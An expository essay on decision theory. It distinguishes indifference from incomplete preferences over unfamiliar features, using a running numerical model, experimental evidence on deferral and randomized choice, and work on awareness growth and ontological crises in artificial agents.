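# Indifference and incomplete preference: what to do about features of the world on which people have no settled view

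## Having no preference: the basic ideas

A person who prefers neither of two options may be indifferent, valuing them equally, or may have incomplete preferences, with no settled ranking of them. Suppose a council engineer asks a resident which of two street lamps she would like outside her house. The lamps cost the same and shine equally brightly, but one also gives off a little ultraviolet light, which she cannot see. "I have no preference," she answers. She may mean that she has thought about ultraviolet light and it makes no difference to her. Or she may mean that she has never thought about it. It might matter for the moths, for the curtains, or for some reason she has yet to hear of, and she has no view on how much. If the ultraviolet lamp then turns out to be slightly cheaper, an indifferent resident will want it, but a resident with no view may still be unable to say which she prefers.

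Standard economic theory assumes that a person can rank any two options, which leaves no room for the resident with no view. Its founders had doubts about this assumption. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made it an axiom of their theory of expected utility, yet they thought it "very dubious" that this idealization was appropriate, as Cailloux and Destercke (2018) recall in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*. Leonard Savage, who derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, wrote in 1954 of sensations of indecision "which we may be reluctant to identify with indifference", a remark that Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin (2017) discuss in *Incomplete Variational Preferences*. By 1962 Robert Aumann had published a utility theory without the axiom.

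### Preference, indifference and gaps

A preference, as the term is used here, is one person's comparative evaluation of two options. Definitions usually start with weak preference, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*. A person weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, when they regard A as at least as good as B. They strictly prefer A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, which is what people ordinarily mean by "she prefers A". They are indifferent between A and B, written A ∼ B, when both A ≽ B and B ≽ A.

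Preferences over a set of options are complete if, for every pair of options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A or both. They are transitive if, for all options A, B and C, A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C.

Suppose we ask someone whether option A is at least as good as option B, and whether B is at least as good as A. If they say yes only to the first question, they strictly prefer A, and if they say yes only to the second, they strictly prefer B. If they say yes to both, they are indifferent. If they say no to both, they have what EJT calls a "preferential gap" in the post *There are no coherence theorems*. Completeness is the claim that nobody has such gaps, so preferences with even one gap are incomplete.

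Indifference is much more demanding than incomplete preference, the other way of having no preference. If two options are equal in value, either can replace the other in any comparison. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Hard Choices*, calls this principle the substitutability of equality. The economist Michael Mandler (2025), in *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*, uses the same idea to define two options as indifferent when every option better than one is also better than the other, and every option worse than one is also worse than the other. A small improvement to one of them must therefore make it the preferred option, and the standard test for distinguishing indifference from incomplete preference relies on this.

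A gap does not allow such replacement. Suppose the resident with no view on ultraviolet light is offered a third lamp, identical to the plain one but costing a pound more. She may have a gap in her preferences between the ultraviolet lamp and each plain lamp, but she still prefers the cheaper plain lamp to the more expensive one. If both gaps were ties, transitivity would make the two plain lamps equal in value to her, and she would not mind paying the extra pound.

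Transitivity is an idealization. The encyclopedia gives the example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. The drinker cannot taste the difference between any two neighbours and so counts them as equally good, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the thousandth. A person can thus report "no preference" because a difference is too small for her to notice. The ultraviolet lamp raises another difficulty, because the resident may understand that the lamps differ and still not know what to make of the difference.

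A completion is a full ranking that keeps every existing preference and fills every gap. In *Preference Structures*, Nishimura and Ok (2018) insist that a completion must keep strict preferences strict, because otherwise a ranking on which everything ties would count as a completion of any preferences. By a classical theorem of Szpilrajn, every transitive ranking with gaps has at least one such completion. Usually there are many, and they fill the gaps differently.

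### Three states that look alike

The resident may instead have a ranking that she does not know, which is neither indifference nor a preferential gap. Perhaps she cares a good deal about moths, and would know which lamp she wants after reading one sentence about what ultraviolet light does to them. The encyclopedia entry calls this kind of incompleteness uniquely resolvable, because there is exactly one right way to fill it in, which could be discovered by observation, introspection or inference. Two other kinds of incompleteness are preferential gaps. In one, the ranking could be resolved in several ways, and nothing yet determines which the person will reach. In the other, it cannot be resolved at all, as for someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

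Cailloux and Destercke describe the contrast as one between absence of knowledge and knowledge of absence, and they show that it changes what an observer may infer. Suppose someone is choosing among a, b and c, and the observer learns only that she prefers neither b nor c to a. If she has a strict ranking of all three, she must prefer a to both of the others. If her preferences may have gaps, the observer can conclude only that she prefers nothing to a.

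Is there ever a gap that is not just ignorance? Chang's argument that there is uses a case in which ignorance has little room. A diner tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and the only question is which tastes better to her right now. On that question her own judgement is, within a margin of error, the authority. She finds neither better, and further tests can satisfy her that they are not equally good either. No missing fact explains her failure to rank them. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, makes a similar observation about careers and houses: it does not seem that a few more years with an analyst would reveal which one we wanted all along. (Chang holds that such options stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity, and are comparable after all. The definition of a gap used here requires only that neither option is preferred and that the two are not equal in value,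 so it covers parity too.)

The argument is persuasive for desserts but less so for ultraviolet light, because the resident has not experienced the feature and has no comparable authority about it. An unknown ranking is harder to rule out when a feature is unfamiliar, and a person may well be both ignorant of some facts and undecided about what she would make of them if she knew. Amartya Sen's distinction between tentative and assertive incompleteness, as Gray presents it in the lecture slides *Optimization and Maximization*, helps a little. Incompleteness is tentative when someone has not yet definitively compared the options and assertive when she denies that they are comparable. The resident's incompleteness is tentative, and comparing the lamps might produce a ranking or leave a lasting gap.

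An outside observer may also see no preference between two options simply because information is missing. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) notes that researchers on voting often treat a voter's preferences as incomplete merely because the ballots reveal only part of them, and contrasts this with a person's own indecisiveness. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), a study of a French university-admissions platform, likewise treats indifference as information and incomparability as a lack of it. That makes sense when an applicant leaves a box empty on a form, but it does not fit Chang's diner, who has already told us everything about their preferences.

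Observing people's choices does not remove the difficulty. In Nishimura and Ok's model, each person has one relation for the rankings she is sure of, which may have gaps, and another for the ranking revealed by her choices between pairs. The second is complete because she always chooses something. She can therefore be undecided about many pairs even when the record of her choices is complete. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) calls it challenging to separate preference, indifference and indecisiveness in such data.

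### From options to features

The preferences discussed so far have been between whole options. The resident, though, has trouble with one respect in which the lamps differ, and the same trouble will recur with every pair of options that differ in that respect. A feature is any respect in which options can differ, such as cost, temperature, brightness or a newly discovered physical property. An unfamiliar feature is one that the people concerned have not conceived of or have never had to evaluate.

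Work on decisions with several criteria already describes options in this way. In an example from Cailloux and Destercke, a gardener compares vegetables by taste, price and the number of meals they will yield, and a function assigns each combination a single value. In the simplest functions, every feature has a weight, which is the amount that one unit of it adds to or takes from an option's score. A person who is indifferent to a feature gives it a weight of zero, while a person with no settled view of it has no fixed weight for it.

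Two options can be incomparable for different reasons. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020), a paper on a formalism that records preferences feature by feature with other things equal, distinguishes cases where the person has said nothing about some feature from cases where she has not said how the features bear on one another. Lederman's opening example is close to the second kind. Mira owns five marbles and five matchsticks and would gladly take more of either. She would give up a matchstick for a hundred marbles, but she can't decide whether to trade two marbles for four matchsticks, or even for five. She is sure that marbles are good and unsure only about the rate of exchange. When nobody has considered a feature, it is also unsettled whether more of it would be better or worse.

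### The running example

The same small model will serve throughout. An option is a pair (x, z), where x is the amount of some familiar benefit and z is the level of an unfamiliar feature, which can lie anywhere between −10 and 10. Its score is

x + wz,

where w is the weight of the unfamiliar feature. The familiar benefit has a weight of one, so w says how many units of x one unit of z is worth. A person who is indifferent to z has w = 0. For a person whose view of z is unsettled, any w from −1 to 1 is admissible, meaning compatible with everything she has settled. Each of these weights gives one scoring function, and together the functions make up her admissible utilities. She prefers one option to another when all of them rank it higher.

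In *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, Mandler (2025) traces incomplete preferences to conflicts between utility functions that a person considers reasonable. Cailloux and Destercke describe a similar method for an observer, who keeps every model that fits what the person has said and draws only the conclusions on which all the models agree.

The rule for the example follows in two lines. The difference between the scores of (x, z) and (x′, z′) is

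(x − x′) + w(z − z′).

As w runs from −1 to 1, the smallest value this takes is (x − x′) − |z − z′|. So the unsettled person prefers (x, z) exactly when its lead in the familiar benefit is larger than the distance between the two levels of z. (When the two are equal, an extreme weight produces a tie, and the pair counts as a gap unless the options are identical.)

With w = 0, the indifferent person scores (5, 0) at 5 and (6, 10) at 6, and so prefers (6, 10). For the unsettled person, (5, 0) still scores 5, but (6, 10) scores anything from −4 to 16. It scores higher than (5, 0) for weights above −0.1 and lower for weights below, so the pair is a gap. She does prefer (6, 0.5) to (5, 0), because its lead of 1 in the first number is larger than the difference of 0.5 in the second. She also prefers (16, 10) to (5, 0), because it scores at least 6. Someone with a ranking she does not know has a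 single true weight. If that weight is −0.3, then (6, 10) is worth 3 to her, and she prefers (5, 0) without knowing it.

Each admissible weight gives one completion of the unsettled person's preferences, and zero is an admissible weight. A planner who sets w = 0 on her behalf will therefore never contradict a preference she has. But he is choosing one completion out of infinitely many, and nothing she has said can show him that he chose wrongly.

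The linear form is a simplification. It counts every unit of z equally, although a feature might be harmless up to some threshold and ruinous beyond it, and it rules out any interaction between z and x. Limiting w also means assuming that, however little the person knows about z, she is sure that a unit of it never outweighs a unit of x. Without some limit on w, no gain in x would be large enough to make her prefer an option with a different z.

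### What each state permits

If w = 0, a chooser may set z wherever he likes. He may also move it from 0 to 10 to gain a hundredth of a unit of x, and the person he acts for has reason to be pleased. A gap in preference does not obviously give him the same freedom. He may still have to choose, since, as Sen (1997) observes in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, decisions may have to be made whether or not the judging is finished. EJT points out that a person may pick arbitrarily across a gap, and that this does not show she was indifferent. For a single choice, picking arbitrarily may even be permissible, since she disprefers neither option. But Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, warns that people who lack a preference and choose arbitrarily can put at risk goals they do have, such as greater wealth, and that keeping to the status quo is the most obvious protection.

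If the feature z has zero weight, moving from (5, 0) to (5.01, 10) is a tiny but certain gain. If its weight is unsettled, the same move may be a gain or a loss of about ten units, and the person's silence about z is no evidence for either.

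## How to tell indifference from a preferential gap

An indifferent person and a person with a preferential gap both answer "neither" when asked which of two options they prefer, so the usual test is to improve one option slightly and ask again.

### The small-improvement test

Three options from the running example are A = (5, 0), B = (5, 4) and A+ = (5.1, 0). A and B differ only in the unfamiliar feature, while A+ is A with 0.1 more units of the familiar benefit.

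A person with w = 0 scores A and B at 5 and A+ at 5.1. She has no preference between A and B, and she prefers A+ to both. A person whose weight is unsettled also prefers A+ to A, because neither option contains any z and so the weight makes no difference. But B scores 5 + 4w, which can be anything from 1 to 9. A+ scores higher than B if the weight is below 0.025 and lower if it is above, so she has no preference between them. If she valued A and B equally, an improvement that made her prefer A+ to A would also make her prefer it to B.

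She would still prefer A to B if A were improved enough. An option (x, 0) scores x at every weight, so it beats B only when x is above 9 and loses to B only when x is below 1. The gap between these limits is narrower when the levels of z are closer together. Against (5, 0.5), it would run from 4.5 to 5.5. An observer who finds both limits can also work out the admissible weights. If the limits for B are 1 and 9, then 5 + 4w runs from 1 to 9, so w runs from −1 to 1. Testing only A+ gives much less information. Someone whose weights run from −0.05 to 0.05 would also have no preference between A+ and B, but she would prefer A to B if A were raised to 5.3.

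Inferring a gap from these answers requires assuming transitivity. If her preferences were complete, she would have to regard B as at least as good as A+, since she does not prefer A+ to B. She prefers A+ to A, so by transitivity she would also have to prefer B to A, which she has denied. Her preferences are therefore either incomplete or intransitive. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact rationality conditions under which arguments of this kind reveal incompleteness. They add that the arguments need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice, and arguably reveal one only if the underlying preferences are complete.

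Indifference can be intransitive, as the sugared coffee example showed. Imagine someone who values the four units of z in B at 0.05 in total and notices only differences larger than 0.07. She scores A at 5, B at 5.05 and A+ at 5.1. She can tell that A+ is better than A, but she cannot tell A from B or A+ from B, so she gives the same three answers as the unsettled person. The observer can tell the two people apart by improving A again. A started at most 0.07 below B, and each noticeable improvement adds more than 0.07, so after two of them she must prefer the improved option to B. The unsettled person needs more than forty improvements of a tenth of a unit before preferring it to B.

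The test does not distinguish a gap from a ranking that the person has but does not know, because she may give the same answers in both cases. Testing more improvements will not help. The observer has to give her information or time and see whether she reaches a view. Even then, it may be unclear whether she discovered a view she already had or formed a new one.

### Why a single score cannot represent a gap

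In the ordinary sense, a score represents someone's preferences when she prefers whichever option scores higher and has no preference exactly when the scores are equal. No such score exists for the unsettled person. She has no preference between A and B, or between A+ and B, so all three would need the same score, even though she prefers A+ to A.

One way round this is to stop requiring equal scores across a gap. Setting w = 0.3, for example, gives A a score of 5, A+ a score of 5.1 and B a score of 6.2. These scores respect every preference she has, but they also rank B above A+, which she does not, so they represent only one of many possible completions of her preferences.

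Another way is to ignore small differences in score. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, discuss preferences in which a person prefers one option to another only when its utility is higher by more than some threshold, δ. Such preferences go back to work by Duncan Luce in 1956. They describe the person who cannot notice small differences, but not the unsettled person. She prefers the larger benefit whenever two options have z = 0 and differ by a tenth of a unit, so each such step must raise the score by more than δ. There are eighty steps from (1, 0) to (9, 0), so the scores of these two options must differ by more than 80δ. But she has no preference between B and either of them, so both scores must be within δ of B's and can differ by at most 2δ.

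Giving each option a range of scores, and preferring one option only when its whole range lies above the other's, is also not enough. B ranges from 1 to 9, and the option (5.1, 4), which is B with a little more benefit, ranges from 1.1 to 9.1. The ranges overlap almost entirely, but the unsettled person prefers the second option because it is better at every weight.

In this example, a pair of scores can represent the unsettled person's preferences, with one score for each extreme weight: x − z and x + z. The person prefers an option when both of its scores are higher. A scores (5, 5), A+ scores (5.1, 5.1), B scores (1, 9) and the improved B scores (1.1, 9.1). A+ beats A on both scores and the improved B beats B on both, but A+ and B each win on one. A database that stores one number per option cannot record that A+ and B each win on one score.

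### Reading a gap from choices

Economists often want evidence from what people choose as well as from what they say. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) proposed a way to tell indifference from a preferential gap using people's choices from several menus (sets of available options). Ok and Tserenjigmid describe the method and extend it to people who choose differently on different occasions.

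The observer records which options a person is willing to choose from each menu. He works out her strict preferences from the menus with two options. If she is willing to choose only A+ from a menu of A+ and A, she prefers A+ to A. For each pair from which she would take either option, he checks whether both options compare the same way with every other option, as Mandler's definition of indifference also requires. A and B do not, because she prefers A+ to A but not to B. The small-improvement test is one case of this comparison.

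Eliaz and Ok also had to replace the usual standard of consistent choice, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a person would choose B from a menu that includes A, and would choose A from another menu that includes B. The axiom requires her to be willing to choose A from the first menu too. The unsettled person violates this requirement. From A and B she would take either, but from A, A+ and B she would take only A+ or B, since A+ is better than A. An observer who applied the axiom would therefore classify her as irrational. Eliaz and Ok's weaker standard requires her to be willing to choose A from a menu only if, for *every* option she would choose from that menu, she has elsewhere been willing to choose A with that option available. She meets this standard because she never chooses A when she could have A+.

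The method depends heavily on which options the observer includes. If A+ is never on offer, nothing distinguishes A's standing from B's, and the observer will classify the pair as indifferent. A short list of options therefore tends to make indifference look more common than it is.

Occasional slips can also make a preference look like indifference. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe someone who chooses x over y 99 times in 100. She passes their formal test for indifference, which depends only on whether she ever chooses each option, but much more plausibly she prefers x and sometimes makes a mistake or changes mood. Even a person who chooses every option in every menu at least once will pass as indifferent among all of them. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore use failure on the test to rule out indifference as the only reason for varying choices, but do not treat passing as proof of indifference.

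It can also rule out some other explanations. Suppose someone has a strict ranking of three options but occasionally tries the second-best one available out of curiosity. She will sometimes choose her third-ranked option when it is paired with either of the others, but never when all three are available. That breaks even the weaker standard, so her behaviour does not look like indecision.

Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, claims that one-shot choices cannot reveal whether a person is indifferent between two options or has no settled preference. The difference appears only in sequences of trades, where swapping incomparable options can lead to a worse outcome but swapping indifferent ones never does. This seems to conflict with Eliaz and Ok's method, but Ok and Tserenjigmid concede much of the point. Choices from menus determine which options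 a person strictly prefers. For the remaining pairs, the observer's decision to call them indifferent or incomparable is somewhat arbitrary until he adds the rule that indifferent options must compare in the same way with every other option. Mandler's 2025 book supports that rule by showing that two options have the same better and worse options exactly when swapping one for the other can never turn a harmless sequence of trades into a harmful one.

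### Paying to put off a choice

A person who finds A and B equally good has no reason to postpone choosing between them, but someone with a preferential gap may want to wait. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) repeats a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, could not decide between them and bought neither. He would happily have bought one if it had been the only one in the shop.

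If waiting costs money, an indifferent person should not wait, so deferral is evidence of a preferential gap in a way that an ordinary choice between A and B is not. The strength of that evidence depends on what people do when they face a gap. Gerasimou compares three models of choice. In the first, a person with complete preferences chooses any option that is at least as good as all the others. In the second, undominated choice, a person with incomplete preferences chooses any option as long as no other option on the menu is better. In the third, dominant choice, a person chooses only when one option is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers. In the running example, the models predict the following choices.

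| Menu | Indifferent to z | Unsettled, undominated choice | Unsettled, dominant choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A or B | A or B | defers |
| A, A+ | A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A+, B | A+ | A+ or B | defers |
| A, A+, B | A+ | A+ or B | defers |

A person with a preferential gap who follows undominated choice looks indifferent on the first menu, so the observer needs a menu with both A+ and B to see the gap. If the person follows dominant choice instead, the observer can see the gap from the first menu.

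Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested deferral in two laboratory experiments at the University of St Andrews, the first in 2013–14 and the second in 2018. They showed participants 26 menus of two to five headsets, drawn from a set of five with similar prices. The researchers had picked headsets that were hard to compare. The only wireless one, for example, came from a less familiar brand. One group had to choose a headset from every menu, while the other could instead select "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the researchers drew one menu at random for each participant, who had to make a final choice from it. One participant in four won the chosen headset. Winners who had deferred paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, while those who switched from an earlier choice paid £4 and £6 respectively.

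Of the 154 people who were free to defer, 54 did so at least once, and they deferred at close to half of the menus on average. The dominant-choice model fitted the behaviour of 81% of these 54 better than utility maximization did, and it fitted 30% perfectly. One participant chose headset v from a menu of v, w and y, and headset z from a menu of z, w and y. The same person deferred when offered v and z together, and again when offered all four. If this person had considered v and z equally good, taking either would have been better than paying to wait.

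The researchers also tested whether forcing people to choose makes them less consistent. Among those forced to choose, 57% never contradicted themselves, compared with 71% of those who could defer. The difference is statistically significant when the two experiments are pooled (p = 0.018), but not at the 5% level in either alone. Part of the difference arises because people who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To allow for this, the researchers subtracted the proportion of simulated random choosers who would have passed the same test on the same menus. This adjustment reduces the difference from 14 points to about 4, with figures of about 57% and 61%.

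A comparison of participants by indecisiveness supports the gap interpretation better. Participants filled in a questionnaire with statements such as "I delay deciding". Among the most indecisive third, 47% were fully consistent when forced to choose and 78% when free to defer. For the least indecisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. If forced choice harms consistency by making people choose where their preferences have gaps, the effect should appear mainly among indecisive people, as it does here.

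Other reasons for deferring are harder to exclude. In the first experiment, participants knew that they could try the headsets before their final choice, so they may have deferred to learn more. In the second they could not, but they deferred on 4.8 menus on average, which was not significantly different from 3.8 in the first. Participants did not defer more on larger menus either, which counts against the idea that too many options overwhelmed them. But some may have wanted to avoid the work of deciding, and others may have deferred for reasons unrelated to comparison. In the first experiment, 58 people deferred at least once when the menu contained only one headset. The researchers left these people out of the main analysis and report that the main results also hold with them included. They say that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences.

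A third experiment, at the University of Alicante, used pairs of lotteries instead of headsets. People who were free to defer were not significantly more consistent overall than people who had to choose, but those who did defer were.

### Selecting more than one option

The headset experiments allowed only one choice per menu. If someone chose headset v over headset w, the researchers could not tell whether she preferred v or was indifferent between the two. Gerasimou illustrates the problem with three neighbours voting on whether to plant trees or build a playground. One prefers trees and the other two are indifferent. If each may name only one project, the two indifferent neighbours might both name the playground, which would then win by a majority even though nobody prefers it. If they may name both, trees win.

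He therefore let participants select several options at once. His experiment used six pairs of £10 gift cards for well-known shops and restaurants, arranged in 50 menus of two, three or four pairs. In the forced-choice treatment, participants had to select at least one pair from each menu. In the free-choice treatment, they could also avoid or delay choosing at a small cost, but they would learn nothing more about the cards by doing so.

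The payments gave people a reason to select carefully. In the forced-choice treatment, the experimenter drew one menu at the end. A participant who had selected some but not all of its pairs then picked one to keep. If she picked from her earlier selection, she also kept a bonus of £2.40, and if she picked something else, the bonus fell to £1.20. If she had selected every pair, the experimenter picked one for her at random. Leaving out a pair she might later want could therefore cost her £1.20, and selecting every pair meant she could not choose which one she received.

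In Gerasimou's latest figures, from May 2026, around 55% of participants made choices that one of the three models explains well. Utility maximization fits 33% of participants best, and the two models with incomplete preferences fit 22% best. His December 2024 version gives nearly the same percentages for 273 participants. It counts a participant as well explained if her choices are within 10% of a perfect fit. In that version, nearly 80% of the well-explained participants treated at least one pair of options as equally good. Nearly two thirds of those with incomplete preferences made choices that clearly separated ties from gaps. Gerasimou describes this as the first empirical documentation of the distinction.

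The result is important, but it comes from only about forty people (two thirds of 22% of 273). Close to half of the participants don't fit any of the three models well. People can also select several options because they choose everything that seems good enough, or because they like to leave the outcome to chance. Gerasimou thinks that one of these two habits may account for about another 10% of participants.

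The high rate of indifference also seems to conflict with Mandler's view. He concludes in his 2025 book that if preferences can be incomplete, there will be many unranked pairs and almost no indifference. Gerasimou's set of options may explain part of the difference. It contained six options of equal face value and no slightly improved version of any of them, such as the same cards with an extra 10p. In so small a set, two options can easily compare the same way with each of the other four. Some of the ties he found might turn into gaps if participants could also choose improved versions, but we can't tell from his data how many.

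In Danan and Ziegelmeyer's (2006) experiment, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe it, participants considered a lottery and a sum of money. They could commit at once to a slightly improved version of either, or keep both original options open and choose between them a week later. In the running example, waiting means turning down both A+ and an improved B to keep the choice between A and B. Someone who is indifferent should take one of the improvements, and so should someone who already knows which original she prefers. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore interpreted a refusal of both as a sign of incomplete preferences. But a person with a complete ranking today might also refuse both, because she expects her tastes to change during the week and wants to be able to choose differently then.

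### Choosing at random

People who have no preference may let chance decide, and several experiments use this to look for preferential gaps. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Agranov and Ortoleva asked participants the same question several times. Many gave different answers and were often willing to pay a small amount to have a random device choose for them. Indifference can explain the changing answers but not the payments, because an indifferent person gains nothing from the device.

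In a later experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva let participants set the probability of receiving each of two options, in steps of a tenth. When the choice was between a lottery and a sure amount of money, people randomized over a wide range of amounts. This resembles the gap between B and the options (x, 0), where one side can be improved a great deal without settling the choice. But Agranov and Ortoleva point out that a person with complete preferences could also randomize this way if she violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, because she can then prefer a mixture of two options to either one alone.

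Cettolin and Riedl (2019) tried to separate these explanations. Participants could choose a lottery with known odds, choose a bet with unknown odds on the same two sums, or let a random device decide. Half used the device more than once, and Cettolin and Riedl argue that no model of complete preferences under ambiguity allows this in the sequence of choices they used. In a follow-up, they charged a small fee for the device. Of those who had used it repeatedly, about half were never willing to pay and about a third always were. Those who never paid behaved as people with incomplete preferences might, and those who always paid behaved as people who like randomizing might.

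The participants in that experiment had no settled belief about the odds, but they knew how much they wanted the money. The resident's difficulty is with the value of ultraviolet light, so the finding bears on her case only by analogy.

In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney reports an experiment comparing the leading explanations of why people randomize. Stochastic choice, meaning choice that varies by chance from one occasion to the next, accounted for most of the behaviour. Adeney also found some evidence of incomplete preferences and of a taste for mixtures, but each explained only a small proportion of the observations. So if someone says she would pick either option at random, that is weak evidence of a preferential gap. It is better evidence if a small improvement to one option doesn't settle her choice, provided she notices and values the improvement.

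### Asking people how sure they are

A more direct method lets people answer "unsure". Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe a design that Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer reviewed and developed in 2015. Participants compare one fixed lottery with a list of certain amounts that increase in small steps. For each amount, they say whether they are sure they prefer the lottery, sure they prefer the money, or unsure. Someone who is unsure about more than one amount then marks her best estimate of the amount at which she would switch.

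The same list would work for the running example. The fixed option is B = (5, 4), and the rows are (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and so on up to (10, 0). An indifferent person prefers B to every row up to (4, 0), ranks B and (5, 0) equally, and prefers every row from (6, 0) onward to B. The unsettled person is sure only that she prefers B to (0, 0) and (10, 0) to B, and is unsure about every row in between. An observer can read the range of admissible weights from her answers.

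He would lose that range if he kept only her best estimate. If he pressed her for a single switching point, she might well name 5, the middle of the range. Then 5 + 4w = 5, so w = 0, and her record would be identical to that of someone indifferent to the feature. A survey that offers only "B" and "not B" in each row produces the same error even without asking for an estimate, because she has to switch somewhere.

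Participants have no financial reason to report the range accurately, because payment in this design depends only on the best estimate. A person may say "unsure" too often because it saves effort, or too rarely because she wants to appear decided. Paid deferral gives her a stronger reason to be honest, but it shows only whether she hesitated at a particular menu.

All of this evidence concerns familiar goods: headsets, gift cards and sums of money. A participant might not know how to weigh a wireless connection against a well-known brand, but she knew what both were and, in most cases, which direction counted as better. Her difficulty resembled Mira's with marbles and matchsticks. No participant had to value a feature that she had never considered. The experiments are good evidence that some people have gaps among ordinary goods. Gaps are probably no rarer for unfamiliar features, but the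 experiments do not measure how common or how wide those gaps are.

A valuation study of an unfamiliar feature would need at least an "I don't know" option, which many surveys leave out. Costa-Gomes and colleagues criticize surveys and experiments for this omission and recommend letting respondents return to questions after more thought. Returning to questions would help with the case that the small-improvement test cannot resolve. If a respondent is unsure whether (7, 0) is better than (5, 4), the researcher can explain what z does and ask again. A range that then shrinks suggests that she lacked information, while one that stays wide suggests a lasting gap. Gerasimou draws a similar distinction for policy-makers, who can decide at once when people are indifferent but may do better to delay when people are indecisive and give them information that could help them reach a view.

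## Why unfamiliar features leave preferences unsettled

A person can have a view on a feature only if she is aware of it. When the resident first hears of ultraviolet light, she learns of a new way that lamps can differ, but her existing preferences may not determine how to rank lamps that differ in this way.

### How a new feature enters the picture

Decision theorists call this change awareness growth, which means becoming aware of possibilities or features one had not thought of before. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, illustrate two forms of it with a tenant deciding whether to keep renting or to buy. She has allowed for a rise in her rent, but then realizes that the landlord might sell the flat, which lies outside every possibility she had considered. Steele and Stefánsson call this expansion. Later she hears that interest rates may go up. They call this refinement, because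 it divides the possibilities she already had into finer ones.

Discovering an unfamiliar feature is usually a refinement, and it can unsettle preferences that seemed secure. Suppose a person in the running example has so far described options by x alone and prefers six units to five. Once she learns of z, "six units" covers everything from (6, −10) to (6, 10), and "five units" covers the same range of z. If her weight for z could be anything from −1 to 1, she prefers a six-unit option to a five-unit one only when their levels of z are less than one unit apart. If the levels vary evenly and independently over the whole range, this is true of fewer than one pair in ten. She still prefers more x *other things equal*. A larger lead in x settles more pairs, and a lead of ten units settles three quarters of them.

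The economist Kelvin Lancaster complained in 1966 that consumer theory could not deal with new goods. The theorist had to replace the entire utility function whenever a new good appeared, and even a full record of preferences among the old goods "provides absolutely no information about the new preference map". Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, quote this passage and try to do better by asking which parts of a person's preferences persist as her awareness grows. One of their axioms, introduced in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), is that she ranks lotteries over familiar consequences just as she did before. In the running example, she still prefers (6, 0) to (5, 0) and would still accept the same gambles between them.

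This gives Lancaster an answer about the old goods, but it does not help to place the new one. (6, 0) ranks above (5, 0) whatever the value of w, even 1,000 or −1,000, so the preferences the resident keeps do not narrow the range of w. Karni and Vierø also assume that her preferences are complete at every level of awareness, which means she has a full ranking of the new options as soon as she can conceive of them. Their model cannot represent the period when she has heard of ultraviolet light but has not made up her mind about it.

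The philosopher Richard Bradley's approach can represent that period. In *Revising incomplete attitudes* (2009), he represents a person by a set of permissible probability and desirability functions, which lets him distinguish making up one's mind from changing it. In *Changing Your Mind* (2017), he adds that people can extend their attitudes to prospects they have only just noticed. On this approach, the resident first extends her preferences to lamps that emit ultraviolet light, with a wide range of permissible weights, and then makes up her mind by ruling some of those weights out.

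### When the objects themselves change

Some discoveries replace the things a person cared about with different things. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an artificial agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, as in classical physics. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and entities an agent uses to model its environment.

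He proposes translating the goal into the new model. Let U be a utility function on the states of the old model, and let φ map each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to a probability distribution over several. The agent then values a new state s at U(φ(s)). A search program looks for the φ under which each model best simulates the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back, it should get nearly the same result as predicting directly in the new model. The two models should also lead the agent to expect nearly the same observations.

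De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first believes that the corridor has four places, then learns that it has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one and split the new middle place about equally between the two old middle places. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models.

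The corridor is an easy case because its extra place introduces nothing new to care about. Suppose instead that the old model contained only x, and that φ maps both (5, 0) and (5, 10) to the old state "five units". Both then get a utility of 5. A translation that ignores a new feature in this way gives it zero weight without anyone having to consider whether it matters. De Blanc also mentions building a single model, assigning utilities to only some of its states and letting the agent generalize to the rest. That amounts to choosing a completion, and the agent would need some reason to choose one over another.

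In the post *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai describes a robot that collects spare change. A prankster replaces its model of household objects with modern particle physics, and it crashes because its utility function is defined in terms of coins and the new model contains none. Humans learn physics without crashing. Wei Dai thinks this is because we keep our everyday model, with its people and objects, and consult physics only in limited circumstances. We can therefore go on caring about pain without deciding exactly which patterns of particles constitute it. He doubts that this will work in a future where people might have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds.

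The LessWrong wiki gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example of an ontological crisis. Wei Dai thinks it is a mild one at most, because a model with people, matter and no gods is much like the believer's old one. The believer may still have a lot to rethink, but her new model still contains the people and objects she cares about.

### Experiences that a person cannot evaluate beforehand

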